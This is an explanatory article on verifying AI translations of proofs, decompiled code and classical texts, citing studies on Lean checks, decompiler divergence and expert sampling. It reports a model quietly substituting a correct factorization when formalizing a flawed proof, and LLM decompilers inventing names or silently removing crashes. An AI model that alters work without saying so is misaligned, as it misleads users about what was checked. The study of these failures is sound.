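Second, the files compiled, which is difficult for a project of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people compiled the files and got the same exported proof.

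Third, the files proved that exact statement. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an AI system could have redefined a term so that a familiar-looking theorem meant something else. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Fourth, the proof was valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's kernel, con-leche, and others that outsiders had written in different programming languages. They checked an export that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

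The number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proof checker nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted after five hours.

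This is about as good as evidence for a machine-written proof gets, and it was possible because the statement is short and its definitions are old and well studied. A proof checker has also verified the classification of finite simple groups, but experts have not spent years examining the definitions used there.

Some AI discoveries need none of this machinery. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, each given by a polynomial. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its partial derivatives. According to the conjecture, if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has determinant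 1, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²) undoes it.

A polynomial map refutes the Jacobian conjecture if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place, because such a map has no inverse. Anyone who knows some calculus can check a proposed counterexample without learning Lean or trusting a translation. They can differentiate the polynomials, multiply out the determinant and substitute the two points, or have ordinary algebra software do it. Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

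### When the proof is right and the explanation is wrong

Mathematicians learned from checking the Riemann proof that the hypothesis is true, but they learned very little about why. Alpöge released no paper with the proof. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the true figure was about 60,000. Readers who want the ideas need a person or an AI system to translate the formal proof into prose.

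The first attempts state their gaps openly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one essential arithmetic bound unproved. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, links each step of its explanation to the relevant Lean code and marks which steps a machine has checked individually. None of these would convince a skeptic without the Lean proof, and they aren't meant to.

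Readers can't count on such candor. No one seems to have measured the error rate of AI accounts of long formal proofs, but there are examples where the prose and the Lean proof don't match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a bad proof. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have believed the wrong factorization.

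Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest results in the Lean code need *m* + 5. The researchers say only that Lean has not checked the lemma, not that it is wrong. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every text anyone could write, so it gives little indication of how often translations of real papers fail.

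A correct prose proof may still differ from the one Lean checked. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a 1995 account of the argument, while his own project follows a more modern one. Both lead to the same theorem, so a reader can't tell from Lean's acceptance which argument the code contains.

If the account of a proof is wrong but the proof itself is right, the theorem is still true, and anyone can safely cite it. But readers may misunderstand why the theorem holds, or spend months trying to extend a method that isn't in the formal proof. A mathematician whose function has exactly *m* + 4 bounded derivatives could apply the lemma in OpenAI's paper, believing that Lean had verified it, when the verified version doesn't cover their case. Before reusing a lemma, they need to find its formal statement and read it as carefully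 as the main theorem's.

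## Recompiling and running decompiled programs

Decompiled programs rarely get a check as strong as a formal proof, but an analyst can compile the recovered source and compare its behavior with the original binary's. If the binary may be malicious, the analyst does this on an isolated machine.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered source compiles | A compiler | Any change in behavior |
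| It passes the supplied tests | Tests with known right answers | Whatever the tests don't try |
| It agrees with the original on many generated inputs | An original that runs, and a way to feed it inputs | Inputs nobody generated and effects nobody compared |
| A proof shows that the two programs are equivalent | A mathematical model of both programs, and usually an expert | Errors in the model; wrong names and comments |
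| It recompiles to identical bytes | The original compiler, version and settings | Wrong names and comments |

The last check, comparing bytes, is the strongest because identical machine code behaves identically, whereas equivalent programs can have very different bytes. It also takes only an instant, while proving equivalence may be infeasible.

Whether decompiled code compiles is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, often produces code that won't compile because it refers to types and functions without declaring them. When *Decaf* made Ghidra export those declarations, the share of functions that compiled rose from 39.5% to 92.8% on one set of optimized programs. The share that passed the supplied tests rose from 34.2% to 80.3%, so Ghidra had already recovered the logic of many of these functions. Code can also compile and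 still be useless. When Kohli and colleagues had a language model recover C++ and Rust functions, 80% to 88% of the results compiled but had the wrong signature (the number and types of a function's arguments), so the test program couldn't call them.

### How Decompile-Diverge compares two programs

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) describes a system, Decompile-Diverge, that automates the third check in four steps.

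1. It writes a *driver* for the function under test. A function can't run by itself, so the driver reads bytes from a file, turns them into arguments of the right types, and calls the function.
2. It *fuzzes* the original. A fuzzer runs a program over and over on altered inputs and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code. This takes up to ten minutes per function and happens before any decompiled version comes in.
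3. It puts the decompiled function into the same driver and replays exactly the same inputs.
4. It compares the results: the return value, the data the function wrote, the program's global variables, and any crash or hang. A difference on even one input is a *divergence*.

The original function's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them down. But Decompile-Diverge builds its drivers and reference version from the original source code, which an analyst with an unknown binary doesn't have. The analyst would have to work out the argument types first, and might get them wrong. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) mentions a system called CHISEL that instead fuzzes against the binary itself to guide repairs.

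Liu and colleagues tested eight LLM-based decompilers alongside Ghidra and Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, on 3,089 functions, many of them from collections that include tests. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% diverged from the original on the generated inputs. The highest divergence rate was 13%, for a system called Nova on one collection. In 77% of all the divergent cases, the function produced a different result without crashing.

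The generated inputs also missed some errors. Of the 15,379 candidates that went through both checks, 1.2% failed a supplied test but matched the original on every generated input. An analyst who has both kinds of test should therefore run both.

### A wrong function that passed all its tests

One function that slipped through is `decode6`, from ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions with tests. It takes the number of a cell in a grid and works out the cell's column *x* and row *y*. The cells run through the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever columns remain. In outline, with clearer names:

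```
D    = 6
band = v / (6 * height)
last = (width - 4) / 6
if band >= last:
    band = last
    D = width - 6 * last
rest = v - band * height * 6
x = band * 6 + rest % D
y = (height - 1) - rest / D
```

Here `/` drops any remainder and `%` keeps only the remainder. The number 6 is the distance from the start of one band to the start of the next, and `D` is the width of the current band, which differs from 6 only in the last band.

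SK2Decompile, one of the LLM-based systems, merged the two into a single variable, `r`. In the last band it changes `r` to the narrower width, then goes on using `r` where the original uses 6. For cell 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the two versions calculate:

| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Band number | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2 | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2 |
| Last band | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 |
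| Width of this band | `D` = 16 − 12 = 4 | `r` = 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Cells in earlier bands | 2 × 8 × **6** = 96 | 2 × 8 × **4** = 64 |
| Position within this band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| *x* | 2 × **6** + 0 = 12 | 2 × **4** + 0 = 8 |
| *y* | 7 − 4/4 = 6 | 7 − 36/4 = −2 |

The grid has 128 cells, so cell 100 is an ordinary input, but the rewrite places it in a row that doesn't exist. In all the other bands, `r` stays at 6 and the rewrite is correct. None of ExeBench's ten tests reaches the last band, so SK2Decompile passed all of them, but it matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. Ghidra and Hex-Rays, whose output is much uglier, kept the original arithmetic and matched on all 100.

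LLM4Decompile, another LLM-based system, also passed all ten tests, and its output matched the original program's on 66 of the 100 generated inputs. It replaced a division with a multiplication that overflows on very large inputs, such as a grid ten billion columns wide. Ordinary users might never enter such a grid, but an attacker could do so deliberately to trigger the overflow.

### More code that compiles, less that matches

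LLM4Decompile rewrites Ghidra's output as cleaner C. On 291 functions from GitHub projects, it raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original on every generated input fell from 74% to 62%.

Compiling is therefore stronger evidence of a correct translation for Ghidra than for LLM4Decompile. A function from Ghidra that compiles has about a 98% chance of also matching the original on these inputs, compared with about 69% for one from LLM4Decompile. Ranking the tools by how often their output compiles would favor the less faithful one.

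The rewriting helped with some functions. Both versions matched for 137 of the 291, only Ghidra's for 77, and only LLM4Decompile's for 42. An analyst who could test both and keep whichever matched would have had a matching version of 256 functions, or 88%. DeGPT, which rewrites more gently by editing Ghidra's output in place, did less damage, matching on 69% when run with a newer model. Still, every LLM rewriter in the study matched on fewer functions than the plain decompiler output it started from.

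Kohli and colleagues found that when more decompiled code compiled, more of it also behaved correctly. They evaluated existing systems on 45,000 samples, and in a separate experiment on C functions they showed a model the compiler's error messages and let it try once more. The share of functions that passed the tests rose from 47% to 59%. This conflicts less with the Decompile-Diverge results than it seems to. Kohli and colleagues compared the second attempt with the model's own broken first draft and judged both on fixed tests. LLM4Decompile also does well on fixed tests, beating Ghidra on every collection that had them. Even in the feedback experiment, the number of functions the test program could call grew by 32% while the number that passed grew by 25.5%, so the newly callable functions were less likely to be right than the rest.

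In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict the Decompile-Diverge results more directly. They generated 1,024 random programs that each compute a checksum, and used three tools to translate the binaries into a higher-level language. Meta's LLM Compiler got the right checksum for 33% of the unoptimized programs and 63% of the heavily optimized ones. The other two tools, McToll and RetDec, are rule-based and got none right.

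But the rule-based tools' failures were obvious. McToll produced no output at all, and nearly everything from RetDec either failed to compile or crashed. When LLM Compiler's output compiled but was wrong, it usually ran to the end and printed a wrong checksum. These results are a good reason not to assume a rule-based tool will work. They also suggest that users are less likely to notice when an LLM-based tool fails.

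### Why a match is only an upper bound

Liu and colleagues report that 62% of functions matched on the inputs tested. The true figure for all valid inputs can be lower but not higher, because a single different result proves a divergence, and functions that matched on every tested input may still differ on others. In functions with known vulnerabilities, the generated inputs missed an average of 26% of the branches. The comparison also left out the contents of the stack and heap, two areas of working memory, because recompiling can rearrange them harmlessly.

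Random testing is likely to miss rare conditions. If a program behaves differently only when a 32-bit number has one particular value, a million random guesses have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that value. Fuzzers do better because they choose new inputs based on which code earlier inputs reached, but they can still miss such a condition, and malware authors have a strong reason to use one.

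Symbolic comparison looks for these cases without guessing inputs. *Revisiting Re-executability* presents SymDec, which explores the original and the recompiled binary with the inputs left as unknowns. For each path through the code, it collects the conditions for taking it and a formula for the result. Software can then search for an input that satisfies the conditions in both programs but gives different results. With `decode6`, the condition `band >= last` would direct the search to the last band. SymDec passes the differences it finds to an LLM, which repairs the source.

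A symbolic comparison that covered every path and found no difference would prove the two programs equivalent. Loops usually prevent this, because each extra pass through a loop creates another path. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, because that is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Proofs are still possible for particular programs. Abusabha and Hwang describe FoxDec, a decompiler that uses a proof assistant to verify the control flow it recovers, meaning which instruction can follow which. When FoxDec can't determine a type, it reinterprets raw memory instead, which is safe but hard to read.

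### Crashes that disappear

Liu and colleagues also tested whether decompiled code keeps the original's flaws. They collected 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, along with inputs that trigger them. LLM4Decompile's versions of 183 functions compiled, but 25 of those no longer crashed on input that crashes the original. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model that worked directly from the machine instructions, produced 66 versions that compiled, and 11 of those no longer crashed. Only 85 of Ghidra's versions compiled, but all of them still crashed.

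An LLM can remove a crash by adding a missing length check, as in the earlier example, or by changing a constant or widening a variable. Running the result confirms only that the rewrite is safe, while the program on people's computers still has the flaw.

Liu and colleagues could count these losses because they already knew which inputs caused a crash. An analyst looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have those inputs, and fuzzing the rewritten program won't reveal flaws that the rewrite removed. The analyst should fuzz the original binary and use the decompiled source to understand the crashes. Checking only for crashes isn't enough either, because ten of LLM4Decompile's 183 functions kept the crash but differed from the original in some other way.

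### Matching the bytes

If the recovered source compiles to the same bytes as the original, the analyst doesn't need test inputs. People who reconstruct the lost source code of classic video games have long worked to this standard. *Decaf* reports that an LLM met it for 38% of functions in one set of optimized ExeBench functions when given one attempt at each, and for 70.9% when given 32 attempts and only one had to match.

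Those figures depend on the analyst having the original compiler, here GCC, and using the same settings. When the researchers compiled the same attempts with Clang, another popular compiler, none matched. The source code hadn't changed, so a failed match may mean only that the analyst has the wrong compiler.

A match is much more informative, but the comparison in *Decaf* ignores bytes that hold addresses the compiler hasn't filled in yet, so it could miss a call to the wrong outside function. A match is also evidence of correctness only for the compiler used in the comparison. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, so source that is correct under GCC may behave incorrectly under Clang.

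A near match is much weaker evidence of a correct translation than an exact one. Replacing "jump if less" with "jump if greater" can change a single byte and reverse a decision. Näumann and colleagues scored how closely recompiled code resembled the original, and for unoptimized programs, correct and incorrect translations both averaged 0.77 on a standard measure. In *Decaf*, choosing the attempt out of 32 whose bytes were closest to the original raised the share that passed the tests from 59.1% to 81.1%, but most of the chosen attempts were exact matches. With Clang, where there were no exact matches, only 63.7% of the attempts chosen this way passed.

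### Repairing whole programs

Most of these experiments test one function at a time. In a whole program, the option tables, shared data and error messages also have to be right. In *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) tried to recover 104 programs from GNU Coreutils, a set of standard command-line tools. An LLM first repaired the decompiled code using the compiler's error messages. Once a program compiled, the researchers ran some quick checks and the relevant official tests, then gave the LLM a summary of the failures.

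Of the 104 programs, 91 compiled and passed, nine never compiled, and four compiled but failed. The official tests caught mistakes that the quick checks missed. For example, the first working version of `cut`, which extracts columns from text, passed the quick checks but only two of five official tests, with mistakes in its output, help text and status code. Two more rounds of repair fixed all five.

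The success rate of 87.5% probably overstates how well the method works, because the same tests guided each program's repair and decided whether it passed. Huang and colleagues withheld the full expected outputs and looked for hard-coded answers, but a repair can pass five tests without being correct in general. Testing on new inputs, or on official tests held back until the end, would give better evidence. Also, Coreutils is open source, so the original code may well have been in the LLM's training data.

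### From placeholders to inventions

Ghidra and Hex-Rays mark what they don't know. Ghidra gives a four-byte value of unknown type the type `undefined4`, and Hex-Rays might write:

```
*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)
```

This means "the four-byte value stored 40 bytes after address `a1`." It is unpleasant to read, but the binary supports all of it. An LLM might turn it into `account->balance`, which requires inferring that `a1` points to an account and that the account has a balance at that position, and neither fact is in the binary.

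Apart from DeGPT, the LLM rewriters that Liu and colleagues tested removed between 40% and 98% of such placeholders. As a result, when code from most of the LLM-based systems didn't compile, the error message often referred to something the model had made up, whereas errors in Ghidra's code often referred to placeholders. Some developers reward their models in training for code that compiles and for names close to the originals, whether or not the code behaves correctly.

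An invented field, type or function is a warning sign even when the code compiles. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with an invention diverged from the original, compared with 20% of the others. The inventions may not cause the divergence, since difficult functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors. An analyst can't reproduce the test exactly, because the researchers used the original source to help identify inventions.

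Running the code catches only some of the details that a model invents. If the model wrongly makes `balance` eight bytes long instead of four, the program also reads the neighboring data, and a good test input will expose the mistake. If the size and position are right but the value is really a stock level, neither a test input nor a byte match will expose the wrong name, as with `balance_after_fee` and `remaining_stock`.

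### How analysts fare with AI help

Running a program cannot confirm most of the names and comments in its decompiled code, so it matters what people do with them. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 48 analysts, half of them novices, to explain two small programs that they could not run. Each analyst had an LLM's help with only one of the programs. The researchers scored the written explanations and divided each score by the time taken.

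With the LLM, novices nearly doubled their rate of understanding, and the study found no significant difference between them and the experts. The experts gained almost nothing overall. They worked through several standard algorithms much faster but spent longer on two functions with custom logic. The LLM's function names were also more accurate for standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding, where 85% were right, compared with 66% of the analysts' names. For the other functions, 57% of the LLM's names and 65% of the analysts' were right, a difference that could be chance.

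Analysts who worked out more names, types and comments by hand tended to understand the program better. The LLM also added plenty, but the number it added was not linked to understanding. The link with manual work may only mean that people who understand a program find more to label. But analysts also did better when they read the LLM's summary of a function and then named the function themselves, which at least forces them to decide whether they believe the summary.

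The LLM didn't increase the number of analysts who got something wrong. Of 96 explanations, 20 contained a misunderstanding, 10 written with the LLM and 10 without. But three analysts described a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) that did not exist. The LLM had suggested it each time, and the analysts spent far longer than average on the functions involved.

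Those analysts used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine mostly newer models working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts, out of a possible seven. People kept returning to functions they had already read, while the strongest models gathered code from all over the program and rarely looked at any of it twice.

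Both programs were small, with 26 functions each, and the models couldn't run them either. Someone who receives such a write-up, however, can usually run the program. If the write-up reports a buffer overflow, they can run the original binary on the oversized input described there and see whether the program misbehaves.

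## Choosing passages for expert review

A letter or a scripture can't be tested by running it, so the closest substitute is to have an expert read the original beside the translation. Such experts are scarce. Oksanen (2026) points out in *INVAR-Agri*, a study of farm machinery manuals, that a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers. Someone with a large translation therefore usually has to choose which passages an expert will read and judge how much those passages reveal about the rest.

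### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an AI system has translated 15,493 passages, and an expert checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. Call the share of wrong passages in the whole corpus *p*. Each random passage is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

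(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading a report of zero complications.

After 300 passages with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is about 155 of the 15,493 passages. The true number of wrong passages may be zero, but the expert can't rule out 155. If the expert had found one error, the limit would have been about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. Halving the limit takes twice as much reading. The rule also holds only for a random sample. The first 300 passages may not be representative, because a translator may start well and get worse.

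Random sampling reveals common errors but rarely finds a single decisive one. If 2.9% of passages are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But if a decision depends on one critical passage out of 15,493, a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of reading that passage, the expert would have to read 95% of the corpus. When the reader knows which passages matter, the expert should just read those. In the Afghan asylum case, for example, they were the sentences about who was present.

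### Ranking Pali translations by risk

Readers often don't know which passages matter, or too many matter for an expert to check them all. The expert could then start with the passages most likely to be wrong, if software can identify them. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested this on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages into English. Metzger avoided the best models so that there would be enough errors to study.

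He compared five *reference-free signals*, estimates of translation quality that need no trusted translation to compare with:

- Source novelty measures how rare the wording of the Pali passage is and how little it resembles other passages. Software can calculate it before anyone translates anything.
- Source distance relies on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It measures how far the English lies from the Pali.
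- Peer disagreement measures how far a translation lies from the other two models' translations of the same passage.
- For back-translation, GPT-5.5 turns the English back into Pali, and software compares the spelling with the original.
- Judge scores come from language models that see only the Pali and the English and rate the translation from 0 to 100.

To find out which translations were wrong, Metzger had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 3,000 of them by majority vote, this time with an English translation by the monk Bhikkhu Sujato as a reference. An error counted as major if it materially changed the meaning, for instance by omitting something essential or swapping who did what.

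An earlier audit, *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), contains a good example. It discusses a verse in which the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's tempter, offer to capture the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. One AI translation has them tell their father "we will bind you with the snare of lust." The English is fluent, but the person they offer to bind should be the Buddha, not their father.

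Metzger selected the 3,000 translations by taking the 500 that looked riskiest on a preliminary score and 500 from each of five bands covering the rest. The score gave equal weight to novelty, source distance and peer disagreement. The panel found 207 major errors, 140 of them in the riskiest 500. Because the sample was not random, Metzger weighted each band by its true size, and estimated that 2.9% of all the translations had a major error and another 9.3% had a minor one.

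In a sample of 500 translations from the lowest-risk fifth by preliminary score, 9 (1.8%) had major errors. That fifth contains 9,295 translations, so skipping it would leave roughly 167 translations with major errors without expert review.

### What each signal caught

For each signal, the table shows the share of major errors that an expert would reach by reading the 20% of translations it ranks as riskiest. Reading a random 20% would reach about 20% of the major errors.

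| Signal | All 46,479 translations (estimate) | The 3,000 labeled translations |
|---|---|---|
| Source novelty | 48.7% | – |
| Peer disagreement | 40.9% | – |
| Source distance | 36.5% | – |
| Novelty and peer disagreement combined | 60.6% | 71.0% |
| Back-translation | – | 67.1% |
| Scores from weaker judges | – | 79.2% |
| Scores from stronger judges | – | 94.7% |

The two columns aren't comparable because the 3,000 translations include so many risky ones. The same combined signal looks ten points better on the smaller set.

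Novelty does surprisingly well for a signal that doesn't use the translation. It gives all three translations of a passage the same score, so it can only indicate that the passage is hard. Peer disagreement helps identify which translation went wrong. Only 8.9% of the translations in the combined signal's top 20% had a major error, so an expert would read about 11 translations to find each one with a major error. Metzger also chose the combined signal's weights using these same error labels. When he chose them on some passages and tested them on others, the share of major errors caught averaged 54.9%.

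Back-translation added little to the combined signal. It caught 139 major errors in its top 20%, but the combined signal had already caught 128 of them. Using both raised the share of major errors caught from 71.0% to 72.5% and required extra model calls.

The stronger judges' scores were by far the best signal of major errors. Reviewing only the 10% of translations they scored lowest, or 300 translations, would catch 169 of the 207 major errors (81.6%). The other 38 would be among the 2,700 unreviewed translations, so about 1.4% of those would still have a major error.

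That result is probably too optimistic, only partly because of the enriched sample. The stronger judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same three models that had labeled which translations were wrong. They saw Sujato's English only when labeling, but their scores still partly reflect agreement with their own labels.

Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 of the translations himself and found 91 major errors. The 10% that the judges ranked riskiest contained 43 of them, or 47.3%, compared with 81.6% on the panel's labels. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 10% of 500 is 50 translations, so even a perfect ranking would have caught only 50 of the 91 errors. The riskiest 20% contained 67, or 73.6%. AUC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how much the expert reads, and it fell from 0.970 on the panel's labels to 0.924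 on Metzger's. The judges' ranking therefore does help find major errors, though less well than the panel's labels suggested. None of these percentages should be used to predict results on a new corpus, because Metzger deliberately filled his 500 with difficult cases.

### When there is no stronger judge

Metzger repeated the scoring with weaker judges, using Kimi K2.6 and the three translator models, none of which scored its own work. The 10% of passages they scored lowest contained 61.4% of the panel's major errors, and their AUC on Metzger's own labels was 0.789. They caught 127 errors, only five of which the stronger judges had missed. These results matter to anyone who already translates with the best model available, because they have no stronger judge, and models of similar ability may share the translator's mistakes.

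AI judges can do poorly even with more help. In the earlier audit by Metzger and colleagues, a panel of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models saw three human translations of every passage but caught only 10 of the 15 major errors that one of the researchers had found. The panel in the later study caught 85 of the 91 that Metzger had found. The samples differ, but panels of three AI judges clearly don't all catch errors equally reliably.

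Adding novelty to the stronger judges' scores made the ranking worse. Giving the two equal weight cut the AUC from 0.970 to 0.926. Metzger suggests using novelty earlier, to decide which passages to send to an expensive judge, but he hasn't tested the whole procedure.

### Sampling what the ranking passed

An automatic quality score can pick out translations that are more likely to be wrong and still miss most of the errors. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to translate questions about Indian government data from English into Indian languages. Some mistakes, such as "sorghum" for "maize" or "ascending" for "descending," would change the answer. An automatic quality score flagged 29 of 1,032 Hindi translations, and native speakers found 11 of those wrong. They also read 200 random translations that the score had passed and found 4% wrong, which suggests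 about 40 errors among the 1,003 it passed.

About 4% of the 1,003 translations that passed the score check, or about 40, were probably wrong. Without the random sample, this would have gone unnoticed. A flagged translation was roughly nine times as likely to be wrong as one that passed, but nearly four fifths of the errors were among those that passed. The pattern was similar in four of the five languages with flagged translations.

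Automatic acceptance is sometimes weak evidence that a translation is good. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers reviewed translations that an automatic pipeline had accepted and rejected 26.9% of them. The share they considered valid ranged from 95.9% for Nepali to 46.6% for Tamil, so a check that works in one language may fail in another.

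An expert with time for 300 passages might therefore read the 200 riskiest and 100 chosen at random from the rest. If those 100 contain no errors, the 3/*n* rule limits the error rate in the rest to about 3%. That is a weak guarantee, but the 200 riskiest passages can't provide one because they weren't chosen at random.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

All these limits assume that the expert notices every error in the passages they read. In *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation*, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán (2024) gave 44 translators who work for international institutions an English legal text alongside a Spanish translation with 12 errors that needed correcting. On average, the translators fixed 7.55 of them, or 63%.

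If an expert catches only a share *r* of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of *n* passages rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*rn*). With *r* at 0.63, a reviewer could find no errors in 300 passages while as many as about 246 of the 15,493 passages in the corpus were wrong, instead of 155. The figure is only illustrative, because *r* depends on the reviewer and the text.

The person who commissions a review can estimate *r* by planting errors. They make one change in each of, say, 20 passages, such as replacing "stop" with "keep taking," mix these with untouched passages, and count how many changes the expert reports. If the expert reports 16, *r* is about 0.8. The person planting errors doesn't need to know the source language, though they may edit a sentence that was already wrong. They also have to keep a list of the changes so they can remove them all from the final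 version.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) put 13 critical errors, such as negated statements and changed numbers, into machine translations that professional editors then corrected. The editors caught most of them.

Oksanen planted 5,332 errors in manuals in 24 languages. One turned a service interval of 30 hours into 300, and another turned "switch off" into "switch on." A small language model, trained to compare each translation with the English, flagged 91% of the planted errors. It caught 98% of the removed negations but only 62% of the changed units, so the overall figure would mislead someone who mainly needs correct units, such as those for tightening bolts.

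Planted errors measure what a reviewer misses. To measure false alarms, Oksanen added 432 harmless edits, such as changing a decimal point to a comma, and the model wrongly flagged 12.7% of them. When he looked at the model's alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false.

The catch rate also depends on how hard the planted errors are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in research papers. The first set was so basic that the models found essentially all of them, and harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test in which the strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, and most systems did better on blatant ones.

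For translations, the planted errors should also include deletions. Omissions were the most common major errors in the earlier Pali audit (52 of 169), and a missing sentence leaves no odd wording to attract attention.

### Why the reviewer has to read the source

Hiring someone who reads only the translation would be much cheaper, and there is some evidence that this works. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) asked four professional translators to mark errors in Portuguese translations without the English originals, then again a week later with them. Picinini and Castilho concluded that 325 of the 333 reported errors, about 98%, were detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system used three different words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room.

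But those translations, from early 2024, were full of visible mistakes. A system that writes better Portuguese would make fewer of them, and a larger share of its remaining errors would be like the eight exceptions, which included "steep" translated as "incredible" and an omitted sentence. Six of the eight were major errors. The American Translators Association warns that a well-written text can contain mistranslations that fit the rest of it. A reviser without the source may also change a clumsy sentence's meaning while tidying it. Māra's daughters threatening their own father is odd but good English, and only the Pali shows that it is wrong.

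Reviewers need more than knowledge of both languages. Oksanen cites an international standard for product instructions that recommends reviewers who are fluent in both languages and familiar with the product. In the legal test, Prieto Ramos and Guzmán found that six of the seven translators who had entered the profession without training in law or translation missed some of the most serious errors, including the false friend *magistrado* for "magistrate."

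*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared professional translators with experts in natural language processing, the subject of the texts. The subject experts fixed 255 of 353 machine errors (72%), while the translators fixed 194 of 358 (54%). But the subject experts introduced slightly more errors into correct text (33 versus 26), so someone should also check the reviewer's corrections against the source.

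## Translating the text back and comparing

A doctor who can't read Chinese can't directly judge a software translation of her English discharge instructions, but she can have the software translate it back into English and compare the result with her original. This check, called a round trip, takes seconds and doesn't require an expert.

Back-translation suits people who understand the original, such as this doctor or a mathematician who has asked for a formal version of a theorem. If the original is a letter in Chinese, the back-translation is in Chinese too, so a recipient who can't read Chinese has to leave the comparison to software. Software made the comparison in Metzger's Pali study, where back-translation added little to signals that were easier to compute. Recompiling decompiled code and rebuilding an activation from its description are also round trips, but a computer can check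 them by comparing behavior, bytes or numbers instead of meanings.

### What a match is worth

Checking a text this way involves two translations. People will use the first, and the second, back into the original language, is only for the check. If the text comes back changed, either translation may have introduced the error. A good Chinese sentence can be translated back into bad English, and the doctor may then reject a translation she should have used.

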